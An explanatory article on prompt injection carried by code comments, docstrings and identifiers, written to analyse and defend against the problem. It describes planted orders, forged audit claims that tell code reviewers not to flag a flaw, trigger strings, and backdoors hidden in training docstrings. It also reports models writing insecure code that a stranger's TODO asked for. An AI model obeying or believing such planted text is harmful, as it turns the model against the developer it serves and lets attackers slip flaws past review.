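# Code comments, docstrings and names as carriers of prompt injection

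## What comments, docstrings and names are to a compiler and to a model

Prompt injection through source code is an attack on software that uses a language model to work with programs. Someone writes text into a source file, and when the model receives the file, the text changes the code it writes, its verdict on other people's code, or the commands it issues on a developer's machine. The text is usually in comments, docstrings and the names of functions and variables, where programmers leave remarks for one another. A compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, makes little or no use of the wording in those places, but a code model (a language model that writes, explains, reviews or edits source code) receives all of it.

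### What Python keeps

A short function in the language Python contains all three kinds of text.

```python
def price_after_discount(prices, discount):
    """Return the total of the prices, less the discount."""
    # discount is a fraction: 0.2 means 20 percent off
    total = sum(prices)
    return total * (1 - discount)
```

The line that begins with a hash sign is a comment, which the compiler or interpreter discards. The line in triple quotes is a docstring, a string literal at the start of a function, class or module that documents it and stays available while the program runs. The programmer chose the names `price_after_discount`, `prices`, `discount` and `total`, which are called identifiers. Classes and files have identifiers too.

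Before Python runs the function, it splits the file into tokens, the smallest units of its grammar, such as names, numbers and operators. It then compiles the tokens into bytecode, the intermediate form that it executes. Python drops the comment in the first step. Comments are "ignored by the syntax", according to the *Lexical analysis* chapter of Python's reference manual, except that a comment in the first or second line of a file can set the file's character encoding. The remark about 20 percent doesn't set an encoding, and none of it remains in the bytecode.

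The docstring survives compilation. *PEP 257* (Goodger and van Rossum, 2001) defines it as a string literal that is the first statement of a module, function, class or method. Python attaches it to that object as `__doc__`, where help systems and other programs can read it. If the same string appeared two lines further down, it would no longer be a docstring, and the bytecode compiler would drop it. Python's `-OO` start-up option removes docstrings too, and the function above would return the same numbers without its docstring.

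*Token Signatures of Code*, a 2026 paper on the coding habits of language models, needs two tools to separate comments from docstrings in Python. It finds comments in the raw text with a tokenizing module, and docstrings in the syntax tree, the structured form of the program that the parser builds. Java programmers document classes and methods in Javadocs, which *Inside Out* (2025) treats as one kind of comment, alongside short inline remarks and runs of consecutive inline remarks. A Javadoc does the same job as a docstring, but the Java compiler discards it with the other comments.

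Identifiers survive compilation as labels, but Python doesn't use their English meaning. Leanpub's *Code Objects*, a book chapter on Python's internals, prints the compiled form of a small function, which still contains the names of the function (`fizzbuzz`), its variable (`n`) and the built-in function it calls (`str`). A programmer could rename `price_after_discount` to `f`, at its definition and at every call, and the program would compute the same prices unless other code looks the function up by name. A name may contain letters, digits and underscores, and Python sets no upper limit on its length, so an identifier can hold an entire sentence with underscores for spaces.

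### What the model receives

A language model also works on tokens, but its tokenizer forms them without regard to grammar. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) describes the usual method, in which a tokenizer starts from single characters or bytes and learns to merge the sequences that occur most often in a large body of text. In one of the paper's examples, the tokenizer cuts `.factorial` into `.factor` and `ial`. Adding a space after the dot changes nothing for the compiler, but the tokenizer then produces the dot and the whole word, and the model's translation of the program into another language goes from wrong to right.

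The tokens then form one sequence. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) gives the standard formulation, in which the model predicts the most likely next token, tₙ₊₁, from a context of tokens ⟨t₁, …, tₙ⟩. The context is all the text available to the model when it produces its next output. Each new token joins the context for the next prediction, until the model produces a special token that marks the end.

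For the function above, the sequence runs from `def` to the last bracket. It includes the words of the docstring and the comment along with the code, and all of them can shift the probabilities of what comes next. A model has seen many hash signs in training and can usually tell a comment from a statement. Python discards the comment, but no step in the model's procedure does. If the model then writes a new function that calls this one, the words "0.2 means 20 percent off" may well decide whether it passes 0.2 or 20, which is what the programmer who wrote them would want.

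Names matter in the same way, and so does their spelling. Li and colleagues rewrote programs using rules that preserve their meaning, such as changing `snake_case` names to `camelCase` or adding optional spaces. They then gave both versions to nine open models for bug fixing, summarizing and translation. The renaming rules changed average accuracy by at most 0.85 percentage points in either direction, but individual answers changed more. For the strongest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, 6.09 percent of answers flipped between correct and incorrect among the programs that a rule had changed. That figure covers all the rules, including those for spacing, and under a single rule it was as high as 60 percent. The flips went both ways, so they largely cancelled out in the averages. The experiment shows that a change with no effect on the compiled program can change a model's answer. It does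 not measure the effect of a name with a false meaning, because the rules kept the words in each name and changed only how they were joined or spaced.

### Completion, review and agent work

Developers use code models in three ways that matter here. In each, a program around the model assembles the context, and the developer's own words are only part of it. For example, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot Chat combines the developer's prompt with other material, such as open files or data from the project's repository, before sending it to the model.

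In completion, the model continues a file from the developer's cursor. Copilot's first version used only the file being edited. *How GitHub Copilot is getting better at understanding your code* (GitHub, 2023) describes later algorithms that selected snippets and comments from the current file and other sources, ranked and filtered them, and assembled a prompt. The text before the cursor went in as a prefix and the text after it as a suffix, and the model filled the gap. A technique called neighboring tabs searched every other file open in the editor for passages that resembled the code around the cursor. The engineers found that a very low threshold for including a match gave the best suggestions. Even a poor match was better than none, and developers accepted 5 percent more suggestions in relative terms. The low threshold made sense as engineering, but it also let text enter the context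 because of a weak resemblance, without the developer choosing it.

GitHub (2024) has since extended the search for C and C++ to header files that the current file refers to directly. These files declare the functions and types that a program borrows from elsewhere, and they often belong to a library that the developer did not write. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot user prompt process flow* also lists the file's name, the paths of other files and the project's structure among the things Copilot collects, so identifiers reach the model from outside the code itself.

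Comments are also an official way to instruct a code completion assistant. According to GitHub's *inline suggestions*, a developer can write a comment such as "use recursion" to influence which kind of algorithm Copilot proposes. A comment by someone else, in a file that the assistant draws on, reaches the assistant through the same channel.

In review, the model judges code that already exists, usually in a pull request, which is a change that a programmer submits for inclusion in a project. According to GitHub, Copilot's reviewer works from the request's metadata and the diff, a listing of the lines added and removed, and produces feedback comments and suggested changes. A completion model may take in a stranger's text by accident, but a reviewing model does so by design, because the programmer who submitted the change wrote the new lines, including the comments about what the change does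 and how safe it is.

A coding agent is a code model that can read files, edit them and run commands over many steps. The model produces a request, such as to open a file, and the surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the context. The model then produces its next request based on everything in the context. Copilot's cloud agent starts from an issue, which is a written task or bug report, then creates a separate branch of the project, writes code and opens a pull request, all within a temporary environment behind a firewall. A file's comments can enter the context without any person opening the file, because the agent may open it while working on something else. What the agent reads can then affect the commands it runs as well as the code it writes.

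### Text that the developer did not write

In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user steers a model by placing text in material the model is asked to work on, without ever interacting with the model directly. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) introduced the threat for applications that let a language model process retrieved content. Unlike data poisoning, which corrupts the examples a model learns from, indirect prompt injection leaves the model's training unchanged, and the text affects the model only while it is in the context.

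Whether a comment is an ordinary instruction or an injected one depends on its provenance, meaning who wrote it and how it reached the model. The wording alone may not settle it, because honest docstrings and notes that mark unfinished work are also phrased as commands. Goodger and van Rossum tell programmers to write docstrings this way, with "Return that" rather than "Returns that".

Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, turn this into a threat model, a statement of what an attacker can do and what a defender wants to protect. (They also measured how often ten open models wrote insecure code when a comment asked for it.) They divide the context into two regions that do not overlap. D is what the developer wrote: the prompt, the instructions, the developer's own code. U is untrusted: imported files, pasted snippets, retrieved examples, code from libraries, and the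 output of other tools or models. The assistant then draws its completion from

π(· | D ∪ U)

where π stands for the model, as a rule that gives every possible completion a probability, and the bar means "given". The important sign is ∪, the union. Once the two regions have merged, the context holds no record of which text came from which, and an instruction in U has the same standing as one in D unless something outside the model imposes a distinction.

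Prompts do contain some markers, such as the prefix and suffix labels used in fill-in-the-middle. These labels show only where a passage is relative to the cursor, and a comment copied from a stranger can appear in either part.

Munir and colleagues want an assistant to have provenance-aware instruction handling, which means that it may follow directives in D but should treat everything in U as data to reason about, not obey. The attacker in their threat model controls only a fragment of U. The attacker has no control over the model's weights, its training data or the developer's request, and need not know which model the developer uses. In the attack, the developer makes an innocent request, such as finishing a half-written file, and the assistant also carries out the attacker's instruction with the developer's authority. Security researchers call a program in that position a confused deputy.

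Outside text has several cheap routes into U:

- A developer copies a snippet from a forum answer or a blog post, comments included.
- An outsider contributes an example or a comment to a library or template that other projects import. A popular package can have more than 100,000 others depending on it, a figure that Munir and colleagues take from a 2019 study of software packages.
- Someone commits a file to a shared repository, and the file turns up in a colleague's editor.
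- Another tool, possibly another model, produces text that goes into the context.

That last route carries many comments because models write a lot of them. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) reports that comments made up 24.6 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's solutions to programming problems and 58.6 percent of Gemma-4-E4B-IT's, apparently counted in tokens.

Before code models, the known hazards of using strangers' code included insecure snippets and malicious packages. The harmful code had to be in the file, where a scanner or a careful colleague might find it. With a code model, the file can contain harmless code and one sentence of English that leads the model to write the flaw later, in the victim's own project.

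The boundary between D and U is less clear in a real project than in the threat model. A pasted function sits in the developer's own file, and after a few edits it has two authors. A colleague's module is trusted for most purposes but is still not the developer's own text. To enforce the boundary, an assistant would need the history of each passage, which an ordinary source file does not record. The threat model also assumes one request and one completion. Munir and colleagues note that agents may enlarge U as they work, because each tool's output goes back into the context, and that their analysis leaves out the layers real products add around the model.

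## Orders, false claims, misleading descriptions and trigger strings

A stranger can write a comment that contains an order, a false assurance that the code is safe, a wrong description of what the code does, or a string of characters that means nothing to anyone. Each of these works through a different mistake by the model, so knowing who wrote a comment is not enough to tell what goes wrong when a model reads it. Here, "obey" and "believe" describe changes in a model's output. A model obeys an order if it writes what the order asks for, and believes a claim if it answers as though the claim were true.

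### What the model gets wrong

Suppose a developer copied the discount function shown earlier from a forum answer, and the person who posted it wanted to cause trouble.

A planted instruction is text in which an outsider tells the model to do something. In the discount function, the outsider could use a comment to tell coding assistants to leave out input checks in whatever they write next. The comment doesn't have to contain anything false. It works when the model mistakenly gives it the same authority as a request from the developer.

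A false safety claim is an untrue statement that code is safe or that someone has checked it. For example, an attacker might write that the finance team tested the function with negative prices. The claim contains no instruction, so the model's mistake is to believe it. In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote several such claims while trying to make eight models overlook flaws in code. Some described an invented security review, with named reviewers and a formal sign-off. Others cited real standards and vulnerability records to support a false argument. A model that has only the file can't tell whether an audit took place, because audits happen outside the file.

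A misleading description is a comment, docstring or name that misstates what the code does. If the comment in the discount function gave 20 instead of 0.2 as the value for a 20 percent discount, a model that relied on it would pass 20, and the function would price goods worth 100 at minus 1,900. The model would make this mistake even though the line that does the arithmetic is in its context. A careful reading of the code is enough to refute a misleading description, which is not true of most false safety claims. One of Thornton's comments describes a database query as parameterized, meaning that it keeps user input separate from the query's commands, but the code pastes the input straight into the query. Although this comment sounds like a safety claim, it is a misleading description because the query itself shows that it is false.

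A trigger string is text found by automated search that shifts a model's output without meaning anything to a human reader. The search program makes small changes to a string, measures how probable the attacker's preferred output becomes, and keeps the changes that help. With D for the developer's text, U for untrusted text and π for the model, as in the threat model above, it looks for

s* = arg maxₛ π(y | D ∪ U ∪ {s})

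where y is the output that the attacker wants, s is a candidate string, and "arg max" picks the candidate that makes y most probable. Nobody can name the model's mistake in ordinary terms, because the string contains no order to refuse and no claim to check. Munir and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Zou and colleagues that strings of this type, attached to the end of a request, can carry over from one safety-trained model to another. That work aimed at getting chat models to produce forbidden content. An attacker who wants insecure code may not need a search at all, since plain English was enough for the ten models that Munir and colleagues tested.

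### Why obeying and believing come apart

If a model perfectly follows Munir and colleagues' rule that untrusted text is only data, the comment about leaving out input checks has no effect on it. But the rule doesn't exclude the claim about the finance team's tests, because that claim is already data, and the rule doesn't cover whether data is true. If the developer asks whether the function handles negative prices, the model may well answer yes and cite the tests.

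*CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of false text that contains no orders. The researchers gave seventeen models short Python programs and asked what each would return for a given input. Then they added comments that contradicted the code and asked again. GPT-4o drafted the comments, and the researchers filtered them by hand to ensure they were wrong. The programs still computed the same results, but the models' accuracy fell by 13.5 percentage points on average. When the false statements were in print commands, which Python executes, accuracy fell by 13.3 points, so the effect hardly depended on the statements being in comments.

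A model that loses little accuracy to generic false comments can still lose much more to plausible ones. On questions about human-written solutions to programming exercises, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 73.8 percent right from clean code. Its accuracy fell by 7.1 points with generic false comments and by 32.1 points with credible but wrong hints about the program's behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 18.8 and 17.2 points respectively.

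These models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and they answered without working through the program first. Step-by-step reasoning made them more robust, but the generic false statements still lowered their accuracy by up to 14 percent in relative terms. The task probably matters too, since Thornton's false comments had no statistically significant effect on whether models found flaws in code.

Conversely, a model could check every statement in a file against the code and still carry out a planted instruction, because an order isn't true or false. A test that counts how often a model carries out planted orders gives little information about how it will handle a forged audit, so a developer choosing an assistant would need results for both.

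### A TODO for an insecure feature

Programmers mark unfinished work with the word TODO, and a TODO can specify a feature that is insecure by design. In one of Munir and colleagues' test files, a web page takes the name of a program from the visitor's request, and the TODO asks for code that runs that program on the server. The comment makes no false claim, and a careless developer could have written it sincerely. In that case it is a bad specification, and the model is at fault at most for building the feature without a warning. If the same TODO arrived in a pasted snippet or a library file, it is a planted instruction, and only its source distinguishes it from the developer's own comment.

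The experiment can't separate them either. Its prompt asked the model to complete every part of the file marked with a TODO, so following the comment was part of the request. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that they never paired a harmless request from a developer with a malicious instruction in a separate, untrusted file. Their results are good evidence that models build what such comments specify, but weaker evidence that a model would put a stranger's comment ahead of the developer's wishes.

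Real requests are often vaguer than the one in the experiment. A developer who types "finish this file" presumably means the TODOs she wrote herself, and hasn't approved any that came with an imported module.

### A note telling reviewers not to flag a line

Thornton's main adversarial comment claims that a team has audited a database query, cites a ticket number, adds that another system filters the input, and ends with an order not to report the flaw. It combines a false safety claim with a planted instruction, so the definitions apply to individual statements within a comment. A defence has to deal with each statement, because a reviewing model that ignores the order still has to decide whether to believe the claims about the audit and the filter.

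Such notes can be honest, because teams do accept known risks and record them. In a code review, however, whoever wrote the note usually also submitted the change, and they have no authority to exempt their own code from inspection. Thornton's attacker is an insider, such as a disgruntled developer with permission to edit the project. For a planted instruction, "outsider" therefore has to mean anyone other than the person whose request the model is serving, which can include a close colleague.

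Another of Thornton's variants only partly fits the definitions. It surrounds a flaw with long, accurate comments about harmless parts of the file and leaves a short, dismissive remark at the flaw. The remark is a false safety claim. The long comments contain no false claims or orders, and if they have any effect, it is by drawing the model's attention away from the flaw.

### An outdated comment with no attacker

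Comments can be wrong even when no attacker is involved. *LLMCup* (2025), a paper on updating comments automatically, describes a method that was changed to return true or false instead of a list of names. Two existing tools rewrote the comment after the change, but both still described the result as a list of names. *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (2024) cites an earlier manual search of bug databases that found 62 reports about outdated or confusing comments in the FreeBSD operating system.

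A stale comment has the same effect on a model as an identical comment falsified by an attacker, so the definition of a misleading description leaves out intent. Intent still affects the size of the risk, because an attacker can choose the line where a mistake does the most harm, whereas accidental errors can occur anywhere in a project.

A mismatch between comment and code also doesn't show which is wrong. The researchers who examined FreeBSD separated bad comments from cases where the comment was correct and the code had departed from it. In those cases the comment misstates what the code does but is the better guide to what the code should do, so a model asked to repair the program should trust the comment.

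A comment can also accurately describe what the code does and still mislead a model about what the programmer wanted. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* tested comments generated from faulty code, which describe the program as it stands, including the fault. Bug-fixing models performed the same or slightly worse with these comments, since they reinforced the faulty behaviour.

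### Commented-out code

Programmers often disable a piece of code by turning it into a comment, in case they need it again. In *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found commented-out code in 85 percent of 6,403 popular Python projects on GitHub. A scanner detected defects in 21 percent of the commented-out lines that they could analyse.

Huang and colleagues tested the effect on code completion with 1,000 files that each had a known defect. They cut out the defective lines, put them back nearby as a comment, and had GitHub Copilot and Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, fill the gap. Without the comment, the tools reproduced the defect in 39 to 59 percent of the files, depending on the tool and model. Adding the comment raised the number of defects by an average of 21 to 25 percent relative to that baseline. Commented-out code without a defect led to fewer defects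 than commented-out code with one. The setup probably overstates the everyday risk, because the comment contained exactly the lines missing from the gap, an unusually strong cue to restore them. Only 207 of the 1,000 defects were security vulnerabilities.

Commented-out code contains no orders or claims, so none of the four definitions covers it. The model wrongly treats abandoned code as a pattern to follow. An attacker could exploit this with a comment that contains no English sentences.

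A truthful warning did little to prevent the mistake. When Huang and colleagues put "Vulnerable" tags around the commented-out code, defects still rose by 15 to 32 percent on average. Telling the models in the prompt not to refer to commented-out code reduced defects by at most 22 percent. The models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may respond better to either measure.

### A linter directive

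A linter is a program that checks source code against a list of rules, and programmers can switch off its checks from inside the file. In Python, a comment that reads `noqa` at the end of a line makes the linter Flake8 skip its warnings for that line. The comment is a legitimate command meant for the linter, which applies it no matter who typed it.

For a language model, `noqa` is evidence only that somebody silenced a warning on that line. A model can misread it as an order to leave the line out of its review. It can also wrongly believe that someone investigated the warning and found the line harmless. An attacker who adds `noqa` to a pull request might achieve either effect, and would also silence the linter. Comments can contain valid commands, as `noqa` does for a linter, so a rule about them should specify whose commands each program should follow.

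### Poison in training files

Training-time poisoning can use the same places in a file, but it changes the model itself, π, so the victim's context may contain nothing that the attacker wrote. Deleting a planted comment keeps it from influencing the next completion, but deleting a poisoned file after training doesn't undo its effect on the model's weights.

Poisoning and prompt injection share some vocabulary. In poisoning, a trigger is a feature of the prompt that the attacker has taught the model to react to, whereas a trigger string, as defined above, works on a model that nobody has tampered with. Some researchers also use the word poisoning for insecure examples placed in a prompt. Those examples act only through the context, so they belong with prompt injection.

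*TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023; final preprint version 2024) showed that insecure code in docstrings could poison a model's training data. A 2021 attack had put insecure code openly into training files. Static analysis, which uses rules to check code for faults without running it, could find those files so that they could be removed. Aghakhani and colleagues moved the insecure code into docstrings, which static analysis tools usually skip. In another version of the attack, the one the paper is named after, they also left part of the insecure code out of every training file, and the model learned to supply the missing part from a word in the developer's own file.

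They tested this on a small model with 350 million parameters, further trained on 80,000 Python files, 160 of them poisoned. With the poison in docstrings, the model offered the insecure code at least once in ten suggestions for 41 percent of the relevant prompts. With the poison in ordinary code, it did so for 42 percent, so hiding the poison in docstrings barely reduced the attack's success. The version with the missing part succeeded for 20 percent. The insecure suggestions appeared in working code, outside any docstring.

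In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) pointed out that removing comments before training also removes the poison. Aghakhani and colleagues had thought trainers were unlikely to do this, because earlier studies had found commented text useful for training. Yan and colleagues added that a scanner can still catch the insecure code once the model writes it, and that TrojanPuzzle is hard to trigger because the developer's file must contain one particular word. Their own attack hides the flaw in working code instead of comments, disguised well enough to get past scanners in both the training files and the model's suggestions.

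In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) use the formatting style of the developer's own code as the trigger, rather than a docstring. The attacker trains an open model to write vulnerable code when it sees that style, then publishes the model as safe. Many projects enforce a style with automatic tools, so nobody has to add anything to the prompt, and a developer would not find the trigger by reading the project's comments. For one type of weakness, a poisoned model with 32 billion parameters wrote vulnerable code in up to 95 percent of cases when the style matched.

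## Why models read comments as the developer's intent

A model that nobody has poisoned still tends to do what comments ask and to accept what they state, and usually it should. The explanation has five premises:

1. In the files that models learn from, comments usually stand beside code that does what they describe.
2. Vendors encourage developers to steer their assistants with comments.
3. Programmers already use comments to give commands to other tools.
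4. Models write better programs when they rely on true comments.
5. The text of a comment doesn't show who wrote it.

Premises 1 to 4 explain why comments influence a model's output, and premise 5 explains why a stranger's comment can influence it as much as the developer's. This explanation holds even if the model has no theory of what anyone intends, as long as comments change its output in the way a developer would usually want.

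### Comments predict the code that follows

Training on source code scores each of the model's predictions with a penalty,

−log π(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₙ)

which is small if the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. If a comment reads "newest first", the code below it probably sorts in descending order, so a model that uses the comment incurs a smaller penalty than one that skips it. Training pushes the model towards using comments wherever they help in this way. Nobody has to label them as instructions.

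OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, turned this regularity into a test. Codex was a family of language models further trained on public code from GitHub, and a descendant of it powered the first Copilot. The researchers wrote 164 small problems, each consisting of a function's first line and a docstring that served as the whole statement of the task. The model had to write the body, which was then checked by unit tests (short programs that check a function's results). The largest version solved 28.8 percent of the problems on the first attempt. The researchers also trained a version to write docstrings from finished functions. For several years developers of code models reported their scores on the main test, so progress in the field meant, in part, getting better at following docstrings.

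Prediction alone may explain much of this behaviour. Munir and colleagues found that base models, which have no extra training in following requests, were about as susceptible to insecure comments as instruction-tuned models.

One objection is that comments go stale, as they did in FreeBSD, so a model trained on such files should learn to rely on comments somewhat less. *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* found that changes that left comments and code inconsistent were about one and a half times as likely to lead to a bug-introducing change.

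A model probably learns to discount comments because some are wrong, but not by enough to matter here. Suppose the code so far leaves a model undecided between ascending and descending order, and comments in its training files were right nine times in ten. A comment that names descending order should then raise the model's estimate for that order from 50 to 90 percent. If a quarter of all comments were stale, the estimate would still rise to 75 percent. Comments would have to be wrong as often as right before the model could ignore them without losing accuracy. The error rate a model learns is also an average over honest files, where errors come from neglect, so it is a poor guide to a file in which somebody wrote the comment to mislead.

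### Developers are invited to steer by comment

GitHub's advice to influence a suggestion by writing a comment, described earlier, is a mild case of using comments as instructions. Aider, an open-source coding assistant that runs in a terminal, can watch a project's files for comments addressed to it. If a developer ends a comment with "AI!" and saves the file, Aider treats the comment as a request to edit the code. If the comment ends with "AI?", Aider answers it as a question. In Visual Studio Code, a widely used editor, GitHub's extension can offer to give a TODO comment, traditionally a reminder to a person, to Copilot's cloud agent as a task.

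An assistant that ignored comments would seem broken to developers who use them to direct it. Vendors therefore have a commercial reason to build models that respond to comments, apart from what the models learn in training.

When a developer clicks on a TODO and hands it to an agent, the click seems to supply the authority, because the developer has seen that particular comment and chosen it. This is a good way to design such a feature. A marker inside the text is weaker evidence of the developer's intent, because it shows that somebody meant the comment for an assistant but not who. Inline completion doesn't require the developer to select a comment.

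The comment form itself may also matter. In a July 2026 example from Munir and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a plain request for code that would let a web visitor's input set administrator attributes, but wrote the code when the same aim appeared as a TODO in a file to be completed. They present this single exchange as an illustration and did not count it among their measurements. It is consistent with a model treating a half-finished file as work to finish and a chat message as a request to judge.

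### Comments already command other tools

In Go, a comment that starts with `go:build` near the top of a file can restrict the file to one operating system. The compiler doesn't treat the line as a statement, but the build tool reads it and leaves the file out on other systems. In Python, the comment `type: ignore` makes a type checker, which looks for values of the wrong kind, skip a line. Programs that generate Go code put a "DO NOT EDIT" comment at the top of their output, in a fixed form that other tools can recognize.

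Models have seen many comments in training that really were commands, along with code arranged to suit them. This makes it less surprising that models respond to commands in comments, but it is an argument from analogy, not experimental evidence. Researchers would need to compare models trained with and without such commands to show that they add anything to the effect of ordinary descriptive comments.

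The analogy with linters is also limited, because a linter accepts only a short list of phrases whose effects its makers chose in advance. The `noqa` comment can silence a warning, but it can't make Flake8 delete a test or write a new function, and a team can search the project for every use of it. A language model accepts instructions in any wording, and they can affect anything it writes or does. Not checking who wrote a directive is therefore a much smaller risk in a linter than in a language model.

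### True comments help

The best evidence that models benefit from relying on comments comes from *Talking to Itself While Coding*, which examines whether a comment's usefulness depends on its form, its topic, the order of its lines, or the correctness of what it states. The researchers took comments that three stronger models had written at the start of their solutions to competition problems, placed each block at the start of a weaker model's answer, and let the weaker model continue with the code. They used four small open models as the weaker models and compared the share of problems for which each model's first program passed the tests with and without the borrowed comments.

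| Text placed before the code | Average change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Comments from a correct solution | +17.2 |
| The same comments with their lines shuffled | +11.7 |
| Comments from a different problem | −20.8 |
| Random text of the same length | −17.9 |

Correct comments raised scores in all twelve pairings of a stronger and a weaker model, by 8.3 to 25.9 points. About two thirds of the gain remained when the researchers shuffled the lines, so the weaker models seem to have used the comments more as separate hints than as a chain of reasoning. Comments from failed solutions made no significant difference, but that result is hard to interpret because those problems were so difficult that the weaker models solved very few of them with or without help.

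A further test avoided this problem by introducing one error into each correct comment block. The researchers had a language model replace the algorithm's name or one key step, which changed about two lines in ten and kept the tone and length. Qwen3-8B solved 53.6 percent of the problems in this test without comments, 70.8 percent with the correct comments, and 48.2 percent with the altered ones. The other three models also lost nearly all their gain and ended within three percentage points of their scores without comments.

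These results suggest that small models often don't notice when a comment doesn't fit, or that noticing doesn't help them. If a model had discarded the one false step, the remaining lines should still have helped somewhat, given how well the hints worked out of order. This inference isn't conclusive, because the altered step was usually the most important one. The comments from a different problem are clearer evidence. They obviously didn't belong, yet they did more damage than random text, and they did the most damage on easy problems that the models would often have solved unaided. With Gemini's comments from other problems, Qwen3-8B's pass rate fell by 34.1 points to 19.6 percent.

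Larger models may well do better, and so may models given a reason to compare comments with code. The reviewing models in Thornton's study found flaws about as often with false comments as without them. A reviewing model can check a comment against existing code, but a model completing code reads the comment before the code exists, so it has no mismatch to detect. A planted instruction in that comment conflicts only with what the developer wants, which she may never have written down.

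Competition problems are artificial, so the researchers repeated the main test on classes that models had to complete inside real projects. Across the four weaker models, correct comments turned 41 failures into passes on the Java tasks and 16 passes into failures. Comments from another task turned 18 failures into passes and 65 passes into failures. On the C# tasks, which the models rarely passed, comments from another task turned 4 failures into passes and 16 passes into failures.

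Two features of the experiment's design probably enlarge the effect. The borrowed comments appeared in the weaker model's own output, as though it had just written them, whereas a stranger's comment arrives with the code the model is asked to work on. They also described how to solve the whole problem, while many comments in ordinary projects explain a single odd line. The experiment supports the claim that true comments can help a model's performance a lot and false ones can hurt it a lot, but it doesn't measure either effect for a comment in an imported file.

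Comments don't help with every task. *Talking to Itself While Coding* cites two studies in which removing comments improved models' results on tasks other than writing new code, and a 2024 study by Macke and Doyle in which mismatched comments made models worse at writing unit tests. But a model that ignored all comments would lose a real advantage in writing new code. To keep that advantage and avoid the risk, it has to be able to tell good comments from bad ones by their content or source.

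### The text doesn't show who wrote it

The source would often settle the matter, but, as in the threat model above, the context keeps no record of it.

Git, the system that most software projects use to keep their history, can show who last changed each line and when, and an assistant could pass this information to the model. This would help, but the person who committed a line may not have written it. If a developer pastes a forum answer into a file, Git attributes the stranger's comment to her. Committers also set the name on their own computers and can enter any name they like, so it proves little unless the project also requires cryptographic signatures. Code from libraries often has no history in the project.

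Another objection is that although the model can't tell who wrote a comment, it doesn't need to. In most projects, the developer or a colleague wrote the comment next to the cursor. If nearly every comment is honest, a model that trusts all of them will nearly always do the right thing, and suspicion would do more harm than it prevented.

This is probably true of everyday work, but outside code is common. Munir and colleagues cite two earlier studies. In 2017, Fischer and colleagues traced snippets from the programming forum Stack Overflow into a substantial fraction of published Android apps, and in 2020, Ohm and colleagues catalogued 174 malicious packages from real attacks. Neither study counted planted comments, so they show that such comments could get in this way but not how often anyone plants them.

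Rarity is also only half of what matters. Let p be the probability that a comment reflects what the developer wants, b the benefit of following it if it does, and L the loss from following it if it doesn't. If ignoring the comment has a value of zero, following it is better on average when

p · b > (1 − p) · L

Suppose that 999 comments in 1,000 are honest. Following one is then worthwhile unless the possible loss is at least 999 times the benefit. For a comment about the order of a list, the possible loss is far below that limit. For a comment about switching off a password check, it may not be, because following the comment might save a few minutes' work if it is honest and cause a break-in if it was planted. A request to remove a protection is also more likely to come from an attacker than a comment picked at random, so comments are less likely to be honest when the possible loss is high.

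### When following a comment is right

An assistant may also be able to ask the developer. If a question takes c minutes of the developer's time and brings a reliable answer, asking is better than following the comment when c < (1 − p) · L, and better than ignoring it when c < p · b. If an honest comment saves 5 minutes, a planted one loses 10,000, and the probability that a comment is honest is still 999 in 1,000, then following the comment loses about 5 minutes on average, ignoring it gains nothing, and asking a one-minute question gains about 4. For a comment about formatting, where a mistake loses a minute, asking would waste time.

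The rules that AI companies publish for their models resemble this reasoning. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the business that built the application, then the user's. Quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority by default, and the model must treat any instructions in them as information. When a coding agent opens a file, it receives the contents as tool output, so a comment in the file has no authority by default.

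Authority can be delegated, though, sometimes implicitly. If a user asks a coding assistant to implement a feature, OpenAI expects the model to act in line with the project's AGENTS files (written for coding agents), README files (introductions for people) and "relevant code comments". OpenAI presented this as a clarification in October 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. It announced no change to this in its summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 editions.

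Since tool output may also contain irrelevant or malicious instructions, the model has to use judgement:

- It should ignore instructions that clearly have nothing to do with the task.
- It should follow those that the user clearly intends and that carry little risk.
- It should ask about those that the user may intend but that could have serious side effects.
- In the remaining cases it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently in its answer.

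Where text appears affects how much a model should trust it. Under OpenAI's guidance, a model should trust an AGENTS file in the current project more than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and should not trust a random web page at all. When a user pastes text into a message without quotation marks, the model should try to infer where the pasted passage begins and ends and treat it as a quotation, especially if the user may not have noticed the instructions in it.

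Anthropic takes a less rule-bound approach with its Claude models. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly describes factors for Claude to weigh. Claude works for what Anthropic calls its principals: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and end users. Documents, search results and tool outputs are not principals, so Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions in them as information, and to take into account that they contain instructions when it decides how to carry out its principals' requests. Under this approach, Claude should consider what a code comment reveals about the user's wishes but never treat the comment itself as an order.

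Suppose a programmer asks an agent to tidy up a module, and a comment above one function reads "do not edit this function". Under OpenAI's test, the agent should comply and mention that it did, because the comment is relevant, the programmer very likely wants it respected, and leaving a function alone does little harm. Under Anthropic's approach, the agent should do the same, because the comment is good evidence that the people who run the project want the function left as it is.

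If the programmer asks the agent to fix that function, her request takes priority under both sets of rules. The comment may still contain something she has forgotten. For example, another program may generate the file and overwrite any changes to it, in which case the fix belongs in that program. A good agent would mention this before it edits the file, or at least along with the edit.

Leaving the code alone can be harmful, because someone who has planted a flaw could put the same comment above it to keep agents from repairing it. An agent that silently skipped the function during a security clean-up would leave the flaw in place. If the agent reports that it skipped the function, a person can at least check it.

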